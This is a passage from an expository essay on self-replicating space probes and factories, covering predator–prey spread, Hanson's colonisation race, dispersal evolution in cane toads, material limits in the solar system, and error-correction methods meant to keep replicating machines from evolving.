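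Because the galaxy is fairly flat, Wiley pictures the probes as a growing disc and the predators as a smaller disc that starts growing later. He estimates that probes might fly at a tenth of the speed of light and spend about as long at each star as in flight, so the disc's edge would advance at a twentieth of the speed of light. Suppose the first predator appears on the eastern edge after 20,000 years, when the disc has a radius of 1,000 light years. Its descendants spread as fast as the probes and destroy every probe they reach.

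| Years since launch | Radius of probes' disc (light years) | Radius of predators' disc (light years) | Predators' share of the area | Area left to prey (1 = area when the predator appeared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 64% | 9 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 81% | 19 |

The predators take a growing share of the disc, yet the area left to the prey also keeps growing. On the western side, the predators are always 2,000 light years behind.

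The probes keep this lead only while they have unexplored space ahead of them. If the edge of the galaxy is 50,000 light years from home, the probes reach it after a million years and the predators arrive at most 40,000 years later. Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey in a finite galaxy. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, agree that predators would struggle to catch moving probes, but note that probes that linger in explored regions are vulnerable to them. The original probes could therefore visit almost every star, but the geometry doesn't determine how long they would survive there.

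It also assumes that predators need as much time at each star as their prey. Wiley considers predators that make shorter stops because they copy themselves less often, but he argues that they could overtake the prey in only one direction. A predator that builds from captured parts might shorten its stops without making fewer copies. Suppose stars are four light years apart, flights between them take 40 years, and prey stop for 40 years at each star but predators for only 20. The predators then advance a third faster. In the example above, they would catch the western edge after 140,000 years, when the disc had a radius of 7,000 light years. Wiley's argument fails if machines can copy themselves much faster by dismantling other machines than by mining.

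Predators could also keep the probes from reaching some regions. Wiley calls the unvisited area beyond a group of predators a "predator shadow", and if predators arose in enough places around the home star, they could enclose the whole expansion. But if predators and probes spread at equal speeds, their discs touch at only one point, so a single predator casts almost no shadow and neighbouring probes can go around it. A ring with a radius of 1,000 light years has room for about 1,600 stars at intervals of four light years, and predators would have to arise at nearly all of them to close it. Wiley thinks careful copying would make the mutations that produce predators too rare for this. He adds that if several civilisations sent out probes, their ranges might together fill the galaxy even if predators enclosed each one. A shadow also stays empty only if the predators cannot mine, because those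 that can will settle the region themselves.

A single solar system gives prey much less room to escape. Asteroids orbit the Sun at different speeds, so machines that are far apart in one decade may be close in another. A predator that misses its prey can wait until it comes near again, and once every asteroid is occupied, the prey has no unoccupied one to flee to.

### Selection for speed

Selection also acts within a spreading population. Whoever reaches a new star first has no competitors there, so faster lineages win the unused resources. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models this process with colonists who land a seed at a star, build up an industry there and launch more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, that the first seed to land keeps the site, and that technology has stopped improving. He also assumes that colonists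 differ in how they behave, that their descendants tend to behave as they did, and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to decide who is at the front.

The model turns on how many seeds survive. If a colony's resources are R, each seed costs C, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive, the colony can expect

G = R / (C × A)

successful offspring. Staying longer at a star raises R, and flying further raises A, because more seeds fail on the way. The colonists at the front are those who cover the most distance per year while keeping G at 1 or above.

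Suppose a colony's output doubles every 20 years, so that after 200 years it can launch 1,024 seeds. The seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail every two light years. A short-range lineage sends its seeds to stars ten light years away. Of the seeds from each colony, 32 survive, and the lineage advances ten light years every 300 years. A long-range lineage sends its seeds to stars 20 light years away. Only one seed from each colony survives, but the lineage advances 20 light years every 400 years. After 12,000 years, the long-range lineage is 600 light years from home and the short-range one only 400, although the short-range lineage has had far more surviving offspring in every generation.

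Hanson first finds that, at a stable front, on average only one of the seeds from each star survives. If two survived, some colonists could leave earlier or fly further, accept the extra losses and pull ahead. Colonists would also put far more resources into tougher seeds. In the example, if a seed could fly twice as far with the same chance of failure, the colony could launch 32 seeds instead of 1,024 and still have one survivor, so it would be worth using up to 32 times the resources to build each one.

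Colonists spread more slowly if they spend output on anything besides expansion. A lineage that keeps half of its output for itself needs 20 more years at each star to launch the same number of seeds. After 8,400 years, it has made 20 jumps while its rival has made 21. From then on, the rival reaches each new star first. Selection at the front therefore works against making goods for owners even more steadily than it does on the Moon, because the slower lineage never gets another chance at the stars it has lost.

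Colonists use the best material at a star first and turn to poorer material as the best runs out. When growth slows, they put nearly everything into seeds and leave. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. A slower wave of colonists could follow and live on what remained. A second wave that set out from the same place at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would at any time have covered about half the volume.

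Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) revised his account of the region behind the front, arguing that even if only a few colonists stayed there, they would soon fill it with working industry. He assumes that a developed colony needs far fewer resources to defend itself than an invader needs to attack it, because sending seeds between stars takes so many resources. The first settlers could then hold their sites indefinitely, and the mixture of lineages in a region would depend on which ones had passed through early and left colonists there.

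He expects parasites and predators to live behind the front, but does not work out their ecology. He also suggests that related colonists might form "threads", groups that follow one path outward, shut out predators and agree not to aim at the same stars. A thread would waste fewer seeds on occupied sites and could slowly gain ground on its neighbours. The NASA team also expected machines to favour their kin, and in his account the outward spread keeps relatives close together.

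None of this rests on observation. Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He also admits that his 1998 paper barely covers slower waves, or colonists whose preferences change after they fall behind.

### Faster animals at the edge of an invasion

Biologists have observed selection for speed in animals. In 1935, people brought cane toads from Hawai'i to north-eastern Australia to control insect pests, and the toads have been spreading west through the tropics ever since. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies that had radio-tracked 650 toads in total. As the toads spread, the average distance they moved rose from about 20 metres a day to 200, and the invasion front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than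 50.

Two processes probably caused this. First, toads at the front have few competitors, so those that breed fastest gain the most. Second, only toads that have travelled far reach the front, where they breed with each other and produce offspring that also travel far. This second process, called spatial sorting, can make a population faster even if speed does not help a toad survive or breed.

*Constructing an Invasion Machine* mentions that offspring raised in the laboratory, under the same conditions, inherited the difference in how far toads moved, which suggests that the toads were not just responding to unfamiliar country. Shine and colleagues found that the toads first stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and only later began to travel further each night. Likewise, the first machines to gain from sorting might have a small change in a rule, such as leaving a site a little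 sooner, rather than a better engine.

Other invaders show similar changes. Dederichs, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced dispersal capacity in edge population individuals of a rapidly expanding butterfly*, found that southern small white butterflies from the newly settled edge in Germany were more willing and better able to fly than those from France. *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion* reports that beetles on the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen islands travel further at the invasion front than where they first settled. Edge beetles are larger than their relatives, while edge butterflies are smaller, so the same pressure can accompany opposite changes in body size. *It is lonely at the front* reports that the relative leg length of cane toads fell during the invasion and then rose again at the front.

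The toads did not speed up everywhere. Along Australia's cooler eastern coast, the front moves less than ten kilometres a year, and toads at the front travel no further each day than those behind it. Toads in Hawai'i have also stayed sedentary, probably because suitable ground is patchy and little of it is vacant. A small asteroid cluster may be more like Hawai'i than tropical Australia, because the sites are far apart and the machines would run out of new ones.

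*The spread of non-native species* reviews real invasions that advance in pulses and jumps, whereas Hanson's model settles into a smooth travelling wave. *Living on the Edge* lists chance among the forces that shape the front, because each new population starts from a few founders, which may carry any trait forward by luck. Chance would have an especially strong effect on machines that founded each colony from a single surviving seed. A wasteful or defective lineage could lead for a time because it happened to land in the right place.

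The toads also started with much room for improvement. Engineers would probably design the first interstellar probes to be fast already, so mutation might make them a few per cent faster, not ten times faster.

### Could a lineage afford to hold back?

Colonists would not need to race if they could reserve an empty star before reaching it, but Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce such a claim against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light. Nicholson and Forgan's simulation illustrates a drawback of reserving stars. Self-replicating probes explored a box of 200,000 stars, each choosing an unvisited star that no other probe was already flying to. The fleet explored most of the box about a thousand times faster than a single probe when both flew under their own power, but the last few stars took much longer than necessary. Nicholson and Forgan blame "race conditions" created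 by their simple rules. Presumably some stars stayed reserved for distant probes when closer ones could have gone. Each probe also had instant information about what every other probe was doing, which the speed of light rules out.

Another way to avoid the race is to agree on rules before anyone leaves. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that this works only while the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, because it can then send faster expeditions to overtake anyone who breaks the agreement. If a rogue lineage advances at 5 per cent of the speed of light, and the home system sends probes a century later that advance at 6 per cent, the probes catch up 600 years after the rogues left, 30 light years from home. If technology has nearly stopped improving and the probes advance at only 5.05 per cent, they catch up after about 10,000 years, 505 light years from home. By then the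 rogues may have settled thousands of stars. Pursuers that are fast enough must also be willing to fight for what they reach.

But perhaps holding back would slow a lineage too little to matter. In the example of the racing colonies, a lineage that kept a thousandth of its output would lose about ten days at each star, in a 400-year cycle. Over 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy, it would fall seven light years behind, less than half a single jump. Luck in where seeds landed would matter far more. Hanson accepted in 2008 that selection works only weakly against colonists who leave a little behind, and a thousandth of the output of every settled star would be an enormous amount.

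A lineage of probes could do even better by spreading as fast as possible first and serving its builders later. The instruction to stop and change purpose would take up a tiny part of the memory that a probe needs anyway, so it would hardly slow the probe. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race must eventually end. The plan fails if the instruction is lost in all the copying before then, and selection would do nothing to preserve it.

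Even though nothing can outrun light, competing machines would still have reason to spend heavily on speed. Accelerating a kilogram to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes 4.7 times as much energy as accelerating it to 90 per cent, and shortens the journey by only 9 per cent. But a lineage that saved this energy would still be about 9,000 light years behind when its rival had crossed the galaxy. It could give up a little speed without falling far behind, but not enough to save most of the energy. Hanson's picture of burning the commons is most convincing here, because racers would have reason to spend most of their resources on a small advantage.

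### How soon would the material run out?

The race between stars would last for ages, but machines that double every year could fill a solar system within a human lifetime. Menichella (2026), in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*, gives the asteroid belt a mass of about 2.39 × 10²¹ kilograms, with an uncertainty of 20 per cent. A 100-ton seed has a mass of 10⁵ kilograms, so the number of doublings n needed to reach the mass of the belt is

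n = log₂(2.39 × 10²¹ / 10⁵) ≈ 54.4

The uncertainty changes this by only about a third of a doubling. The table applies the same formula to other parts of the solar system, using Menichella's masses.

| Source of material | Mass (kg) | Doublings from one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 53.1 |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 54.4 |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 59.4 |
| Seven largest moons, including ours | 6.2 × 10²³ | 62.4 |
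| Four rocky planets | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 66.7 |
| Everything except the Sun | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 74.5 |

Once machines had consumed the belt, 20 more doublings would exhaust the whole solar system outside the Sun, including the Earth. But the giant planets make up 96 per cent of that mass, and Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are of little use for building machines.

Limits on ground, energy and transport would slow the doubling of factories long before the mass ran out. Ceres has enough mass for 53 doublings, but factories 120 metres across would cover its surface after 28. At that point they would contain only one part in 38 million of its mass. To keep doubling, they would have to dig downward, build on top of one another or move elsewhere.

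Sunlight is also 7.3 times weaker in the belt, at 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A factory that can copy itself in a year of full sunlight near the Earth would need more than seven years there with the same area of solar cells, and 54 doublings would take about 400 years. Larger canopies would restore the speed but add to the mass that each factory has to copy.

Moving between asteroids takes time that a machine could spend copying itself. During a two-year journey, one factory left at home would become four. Leaving is therefore worthwhile only when the home site is running short of resources. Hanson reaches the same conclusion about stars. In his travelling-wave model, colonists launch seeds only after growth at home has begun to slow. The belt's material is also unevenly distributed. Menichella puts 62 per cent of it in the four largest asteroids, so whoever held them would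 control most of the belt. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (2018) attributes only about 4.5 per cent to small bodies and dust.

Travel to other stars could not keep the doubling going. If a population occupies a sphere of radius r that expands at speed w, its volume grows by a fraction 3w/r each year. A population with growth rate g outruns the expansion once

r > 3w/g

Wiley discusses a calculation of this kind by McInnes, who found that a population growing by 1 per cent a year would hit the limit at 300 light years even if it expanded at the speed of light. At Wiley's more realistic speed, a twentieth of that, the limit is 15 light years, and only 52 stars are that close. For machines that double every year, the limit is about a fifth of a light year. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so they would have to stop doubling every year before they reached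 it.

Scarce elements would reduce the number of machines much more than they would shorten the time before material ran out. Suppose that asteroids have the composition of lunar soil. A factory built from 18 elements needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, so the belt could supply about 5 × 10¹⁴ factories instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁶, and growth would reach that limit only five or six doublings sooner. A factory that uses the 84 elements of American industry needs 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram, which lowers the number to 8 × 10¹² but brings the limit less than 12 doublings sooner. If the doubling time is known, a forecast of when material would run out is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of machines depends heavily on their design.

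### The advantage of a head start

Exponential growth puts a late starter at a large disadvantage. Suppose two owners land identical seeds in the belt a year apart, and both lineages double every year until no material is left. The first owner ends up with two-thirds of the material. If the gap is five years, the first owner gets 97 per cent.

Giving output to people has a similar effect. If both owners' machines land at the same time but one owner takes a tenth of the output as goods from the start, that owner's lineage ends up with about 2 per cent of the belt. Both owners therefore have a reason to take no goods until the material has run out, even if neither wants machines that work only for themselves. Selection among the machines would also work against giving output to people.

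With secure claims, the owner who took a tenth of the output as early goods would be delayed by about six years instead of losing nearly the whole belt. If each owner held half of the belt and could keep the other out, that owner would fill its half in about 59 years instead of 53. Such claims would be far easier to enforce in the belt than between stars, since a signal crosses the belt in less than an hour. Space law may not recognise them, however.

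These calculations assume that every machine can reach fresh material immediately, which exaggerates the winner's share. Travel times and crowding would give a later lineage a chance to settle asteroids that the first had not reached. It might do best to land on the far side of the belt, or to choose material that the first lineage could not process.

### What happens when supplies run short

When ground or some element becomes scarce, the machines that need the least of it have an advantage, as in the models of Holt and Polis. Machines can also keep others away from it. In Hanson's account, late arrivals must live on whatever the first colonists "chose to not use, hide, destroy, or defend". A lineage might spread a few machines across a large area to hold it, or remove the scarce element from ground it does not yet need. Guarding a site leaves less output for copying, so exclusion should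 be most worthwhile where the resource is concentrated, as in the four largest asteroids, and least worthwhile where it is spread thinly over thousands of small ones.

Different designs may also come to compete less directly. Suppose that a site can supply 400 tons of copper and 400 tons of phosphorus. Each type C machine needs three tons of copper and one of phosphorus, while each type D machine needs one ton of copper and three of phosphorus. Either type alone can reach 133 machines before it runs out of its main element, but the site could supply 100 of each type together, which would use up both elements. If type C arrives first, it leaves most of the phosphorus untouched, and every worn-out type C machine contains enough copper for three of type D. Ecologists have found that two species can live together when each runs short of a different resource first. In space, lineages could come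 to specialise in metallic, stony or carbon-rich asteroids, which would reduce both fighting and waste.

While supplies last, a machine accumulates material faster by copying itself than by storing some of its output for later. If a machine that puts all its output into copying becomes two in a year, one that stores a tenth of its output becomes only 1.87, with enough stored for another 0.10. The two machines contain more material in total, and all of it can work. Storage makes sense only if a machine can gather a scarce element faster than it can build with it, or if a stockpile is safer than a working machine. A stockpile may well be less safe, because refined metal has no defenses and a predator would not need to dismantle it.

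Once all of the scarcest element is inside machines, new copies can come only from old ones. If machines last 20 years, about 5 per cent of them wear out each year, and their wrecks supply the element for every new one. If factories recover 95 per cent of the element from each wreck, the population halves in about 270 years. With 99 per cent recovery, this takes nearly 1,400 years. If two lineages with these recovery rates each recycle only their own wrecks, the more efficient one doubles its numbers relative to the other about every 340 years. Selection would therefore favour efficient recycling on a full site and speed at the frontier, and a lineage shaped by one would be poorly adapted to the other.

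Predation would make machines recover the element more often, and some would be lost each time. If attacks cut the average life of a machine from 20 years to ten, and 95 per cent of the element were recovered each time, the population would halve in 135 years instead of 270.

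## Can machines be designed so that they do not evolve?

Traits such as speed, economical use of resources or a tendency to dismantle other machines can spread through a population only if copies differ and pass their differences on. If every machine were an exact duplicate of its seed, there would be no differences for selection to act on. Scientists have argued since the early 1980s about whether engineers could make copying accurate enough to prevent evolution.

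### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

In a 1983 reply to Frank Tipler, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because mutated probes might destroy their makers' home world, or multiply without limit and turn the matter of the galaxy into more probes. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler had.

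In his 1980 paper, Tipler accepted that probes might mutate, but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. They could design the machines so that an altered copy would never function. Keith Wiley adopts this argument in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* and suggests that a simple checksum might be enough.

Readers of *Physics Today* had raised the same worry a year before Sagan and Newman. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a collection of letters about Tipler's argument, the physicist Gregory Benford wrote that cosmic rays would "sleet through" the machines and that no template can guarantee a faithful copy. He expected a wise society to keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light years) of home. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that some machines would cannibalise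 others for raw materials, 23 years before Chyba and Hand suggested it. They thought the only question was how long the machines would be able to recognise their own kind, since a system that never made an error would need infinite energy.

Both sides accept that copying errors will occur, but they disagree about how rare engineers can make them. How rare the errors need to be depends on how many copies the machines make.

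### How many copies have to be right?

Wiley compares a runaway probe to a cancer. Sending one probe to each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would take about 10¹¹ copyings. The cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as many. He concludes that even if probes were no better protected than cells, the risk of a cancerous probe in the whole galaxy would be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer. Roughly two people in five develop cancer, so the risk for the galaxy would be about four in a million.

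This result depends on sending only one probe to each star. Turning the asteroid belt into one-ton machines would produce about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. That would take as many replications as there are cell divisions in 240 human lifetimes, and 240 people would develop about a hundred cancers in total. By Wiley's own comparison, machines that stay and multiply around a single star are in far more danger than his whole fleet of explorers.

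A cancer also usually dies with its host, and the host's children start from cells that do not carry the tumour. A lineage of machines has no host, so a harmful change could persist and further changes could build on it. A few cancers have outlived their hosts. One that began in a dog thousands of years ago is still alive because its cells pass from dog to dog during mating.

But defences against cancer can be stronger than those of the human body. The largest whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people do, yet they do not seem to have more cancer, so evolution must have strengthened their protection. Unlike evolution, engineers can calculate how much protection they need before they build anything.

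### Checksums and spare copies

A checksum is a short number calculated from a long message. A machine that has copied its tape repeats the calculation on the copy, and if the result is different, the copy contains an error. The simplest method is to add up the digits. The digits 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5 add up to 14, so if the copier turns the 4 into a 7, the total rises to 17. This method misses errors that cancel out. If the copier also turns the 5 into a 2, the total is 14 again.

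Better methods scramble the whole message, so that any change gives what is in effect a random result. A checksum of 128 bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an altered tape has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, of giving the right one. Suppose machines make 10¹⁸ copies and every copy has a random error. The expected number of altered tapes that pass the check is

10¹⁸ × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹

Even if this happened around each of 100 billion stars, the chance that any altered tape would pass the check would be about one in three billion. The check adds 128 bits to a tape that may have a trillion.

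Freitas and Merkle describe using the checksum as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, the new machine stops all further construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. This design is deliberately brittle, so even a harmless change to the tape prevents the machine from reproducing.

A checksum finds errors but does not repair them, and a machine that rejected every faulty tape might rarely finish a copy. The machine can avoid this by storing several copies of the tape and taking a majority vote on each bit. The table assumes that a tape has 10¹² bits, that each stored bit has one chance in a trillion of being wrong, and that the errors are independent.

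| Stored copies of the tape | Expected errors in a new tape | Expected errors in 10¹⁸ new tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10¹⁸ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻²³ | 0.00001 |

The Nadjs were right that perfect copying is impossible, but very nearly perfect copying does not take many resources. The machine needs five times as much memory to make errors 10²³ times rarer. Ellery and Eiben point out in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that the resources needed for correction rise only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

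Ellery and Eiben, who are designing a self-replicating machine for the Moon, propose giving it five copies of its instructions, following the example of the Space Shuttle's five computers. They would add error-correcting codes, which need less extra data than whole spare copies. Spacecraft already use two such codes, one inside the other. The outer code adds 32 symbols to every 223 symbols of data, so the receiver can correct up to 16 wrong symbols among the 255. The inner code then doubles the length, making the message about 2.3 times as long as the original data.

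An error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵ has been proposed as desirable for a population of up to a million machines, though the right figure depends on the length of the instructions. That rate would be too high for a tape of 10¹² bits. One copy in a thousand would have an error, so a million machines would include about a thousand mutants unless a checksum stopped them.

Errors also accumulate in storage, for example from cosmic rays during a long flight. A probe can regularly compare its five copies and repair any differences. Doing this a hundred times during the flight instead of once at the end makes a lasting error 10,000 times less likely, because three copies would have to go wrong at the same place between one check and the next.

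Tipler's side has the better argument about random errors on the tape, because engineers know how to make them so rare that even a very large population would probably have none.

### When errors destroy a lineage

Too many errors can stop a population from evolving in a different way, because the machines break down before any of them improve. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. If a tape has L symbols and the copier misreads each one with probability R, the chance of a perfect copy is about

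F = e^(−RL)

Suppose that an intact machine makes σ times as many copies as an altered one. Intact machines can hold their share of the population only if σF is greater than 1, which means that

RL < ln σ

RL is the average number of errors per copy. If RL exceeds a limit called the error threshold, copying produces altered machines faster than selection can remove them, and the original design disappears even though intact machines make more copies than altered ones. The threshold is 0.69 errors per copy if intact machines make twice as many copies as altered ones, and 2.3 if they make ten times as many.

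A lunar factory whose copier makes one error per tape would exceed the lower of these limits if every symbol mattered. If nine-tenths of the symbols had no effect, only a tenth of an error per copy would matter on average, and the design would survive.

To explain the Fermi paradox, Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that probes would accumulate errors from one generation to the next until they no longer worked, so even an ambitious civilisation would never fill the galaxy. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, replies that designers can make copying as accurate as they like. Kowald's explanation seems to assume that builders able to send working factories to other stars would not use a precaution against errors that is used on every modern spacecraft.

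A lineage can keep working, however, with far less accurate copying than it would need to avoid varying. A line of probes that travels 50,000 light years in jumps of ten makes 5,000 successive copies. If each copy has one chance in a thousand of a slightly harmful error that selection does not remove, fewer than 1 per cent of such lines arrive unaltered. Selection could miss such errors in Hanson's race between colonies, where luck plays a large part in which seed survives. If the chance is one in a billion, almost every line arrives unaltered. Yet among 100 billion probes, about a hundred would still have changed, and one of those might be a predator. Builders who cared only about the success of the mission would have no reason to make the copying more accurate.

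Ellery also argues that predators are unlikely to evolve because probes would need only 24 generations to fill the galaxy. If every probe makes two more and keeps working, the population triples in each generation and reaches about 282 billion after 24. (Ellery gets 424 billion because he counts each working machine again in every generation.) Both counts leave out distance. Ellery's first probes travel for 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, covering ten light years. After 24 such flights, the furthest probes would be 240 light years from home, and at the density of stars he uses, only about 230,000 stars are that close. To reach the far side of the galaxy in 24 generations, probes would have to fly some 2,000 light years at a time and pass most of the stars on the way. If they stopped at nearby stars instead, they would need thousands of generations to get there, and mutations could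 appear in any of them.

### Changes that a checksum does not catch

The figure of 3 × 10⁻²¹ also depends on the checker working. Suppose wear disables the checker in one machine in a million, and once in a million copies an error ruins the part of the tape that describes the checker. If both happen together, the parent approves the faulty tape, and its offspring inherit no working checker. The chance of this is one in 10¹² for each copy, so it should happen about a million times among 10¹⁸ copies. A longer checksum would not reduce that number. Three checkers that must all approve a tape would reduce the expected number to one-millionth, provided that they fail independently, which they would not if they shared a design flaw.

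Most lineages that lost their error checkers would probably decline, because most errors do harm, but some might do well. In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, six of twelve populations of *E. coli* evolved to mutate much faster than their ancestors, generally after losing part of their ability to repair DNA. Cells that mutate often are more likely to acquire a useful mutation, and their high mutation rate spreads along with it.

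Some faults can pass from parent to offspring without appearing on the tape. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine with a bent arm builds offspring with straight arms only if it can still build what the tape describes. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, who warns of "physical mutation", in which an error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to a prion, a misfolded protein that causes other proteins to misfold in the same way even though the genes for them are intact.

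Factories could evolve through errors in their measuring tools even if the tape were copied perfectly. If a factory's length gauge is 1 per cent short, everything it builds is 1 per cent too small in each direction, including its offspring's gauge. The offspring needs 3 per cent less material and might copy itself a little sooner, so selection could favour the faulty gauge. A factory could prevent this by checking its gauge against something that is the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, but other tools have no such natural standard.

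Machines might also pass on what they have learned. Ellery and Eiben want to prevent this by training the machines' control circuits on Earth and then fixing them permanently. They acknowledge that circuits made on the Moon will vary slightly and need individual adjustment, which is a form of learning. Ellery also writes that a probe must adapt to unfamiliar star systems and that this implies learning or evolution, yet recommends read-only programs so that the probe cannot depart from its instructions. A compromise would be to let each machine learn during its own life but start its offspring from the original program. Freitas and Merkle consider replicators less safe the more of their memory they can pass on. But machines that start from the original program would have to relearn the same lessons, and a rival lineage that inherited those lessons could copy itself sooner.

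A machine may also have good reason to alter its offspring. In an extract in Nautilus, Arik Kershenbaum imagines a probe that builds one offspring to swim and another to fly. The swimmer's own offspring then specialise in deep or shallow water. Each copy matches its parent's plan, but after many generations the machines are as varied as animals. A checksum shows only that a copy agrees with the plan, and a machine that can revise the plan can calculate a new checksum for it. Designers could instead require a digital signature, a number that any machine can test but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the key stayed on Earth, a distant probe might wait centuries for approval to build a swimmer.

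Some engineers have wanted spacecraft to evolve. NASA's *Darwinian Design* (1999) describes a proposal by David Noever and Subbiah Baskaran of the Marshall Space Flight Center. A computer would treat the choices in a mission's design as genes, combine them, test the resulting missions against one another and breed from the best. It might find, for example, that plastic parts could safely replace hardened ceramics that cost ten times as much. Engineers could also radio improvements to a spacecraft in flight and use the data it sent back to breed better designs. These craft would not copy themselves, and people would set the goals by which the computer judged them, so the proposal is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. But it shows why builders might want their designs to change. Freitas and Merkle warn that evolvable machines are likely to gain abilities faster than centrally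 planned ones, and describe this as a temptation that conflicts with public safety.

Selection can also act on machines that never change. Suppose that ten companies land ten different designs on the Moon and every copy is perfect. The design that copies itself fastest will come to outnumber the others. Freitas and Merkle cite a distinction between "units of selection", which differ from one another but always copy exactly, and "units of evolution", which also produce new variants. Once the fastest design had taken over, the mix of designs would stay the same until somebody landed an eleventh. But if the companies kept revising their designs to match the machines that spread best, their engineers would introduce new variants even though the machines copied themselves perfectly.

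### Designs that resist improvement

Designers can also try to ensure that any altered machine that gets past the checks never works better than the original. Yudkowsky, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, observes that living things are easy to improve by small steps because small steps produced them. An engineer reaches a design by reasoning, often in large leaps, and may arrive at one that any small change would break. Ellery and Eiben mention experiments in Avida that found self-copying programs for which every possible mutation prevents further copying.

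Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has checked that probable mutations cannot improve a replicator's design. For a tape of 10¹² bits, testing every one-bit change would take 10¹² trials, and testing every pair of changes would take about 5 × 10²³. Engineers could therefore test only a sample, or reason about the design as a whole.

Freitas and Merkle list further features that designers should avoid. In 1989, Merkle advised against letting machines mix their instructions in any equivalent of sex, because sex is a major source of evolution in nature. Replicators of different kinds should not exchange instructions either. The tape should have a fixed length so that no new sections can be added by accident, and parts should not serve several unrelated purposes. Following this advice would sacrifice some efficiency, since a part with three uses is lighter than three separate parts.

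### Instructions from outside

A more drastic solution is to build machines that contain no instructions for making themselves. A transmitter instead sends the instructions to all the machines, which carry them out as they arrive. Freitas and Merkle call this the broadcast architecture. Each machine is in effect a remote-controlled arm. The signals guide it as it assembles a second arm, and once there are enough arms, different signals direct them to make other products. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* proposes this for colonising the solar system, so that scientists and engineers on Earth would keep all the "genetic control".

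If a machine misreads a broadcast, it may build a faulty copy, but that copy takes its own instructions from the transmitter rather than from its parent, so the error lasts one generation. Faults that machines pass on through their tools, such as a gauge that is too short, could still persist.

Sending the instructions to the Moon would be easy. Transmitting a tape of 10¹² bits once a year takes about 32,000 bits a second, close to the speed of an old telephone modem, and one broadcast can serve any number of factories. Guiding every factory step by step is harder, because no two will be digging the same soil or have the same machine out of order. Each would need some ability to adjust the instructions to its circumstances, and the more of this ability it had, the more there would be for its offspring to inherit.

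The method could work even over interstellar distances. A probe a hundred light years away could build from a signal sent a century earlier, as long as the transmitter repeated the whole message continuously and somebody kept it running for thousands of years. The answer to any query from the probe would arrive two hundred years later, too late to be useful, so the message would have to cover every situation in advance.

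Broadcasting the instructions has two further weaknesses. First, any machine with a large general-purpose memory could record the broadcast, which at a trillion bits is only 125 gigabytes, and give its offspring the recording. That lineage would no longer need the transmitter, and its instructions could mutate. Random damage is unlikely to make a machine do this, but a machine that could plan ahead might do it deliberately. Second, a parasite could forge the signal and take over every factory within range, so the machines would need to test each message for a signature from home.

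### Would intelligent machines let their aims drift?

A probe intelligent enough to explore a galaxy might itself guard against mutation. Wiley accuses Sagan and Newman of "biological bias", by which he means an often unconscious belief that computers cannot equal human minds. People with this bias may grant that machines could be intelligent and then raise objections that apply only to stupid ones. He thinks a brilliant probe would easily notice if one of its offspring were severely and harmfully abnormal. He also argues that if we cannot imagine a group of wise and brilliant humans turning the galaxy into copies of themselves, we should not expect probes to do so.

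The test is a good argument against a mindless plague, but it does little to rule out gradual change. The descendants of human explorers could easily quarrel, compete for territory and forget why their ancestors set out. Hanson's colonists use up the resources of one star after another without any of them going mad. The differences that matter most to selection may also be too small for a parent to classify as severe.

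Wiley thinks the two sides had different civilisations in mind. Sagan and Newman pictured one only slightly more advanced than ours that recklessly adds self-replication to an otherwise ordinary probe, while Tipler pictured a far older one that sends out brilliant and benevolent machines. Wiley's figures suggest that both kinds would exist. He assumes that at least 100,000 societies have arisen in the galaxy and that at least a tenth have sent probes, which makes at least 10,000 missions. If one in a thousand was reckless, there were at least ten reckless missions.

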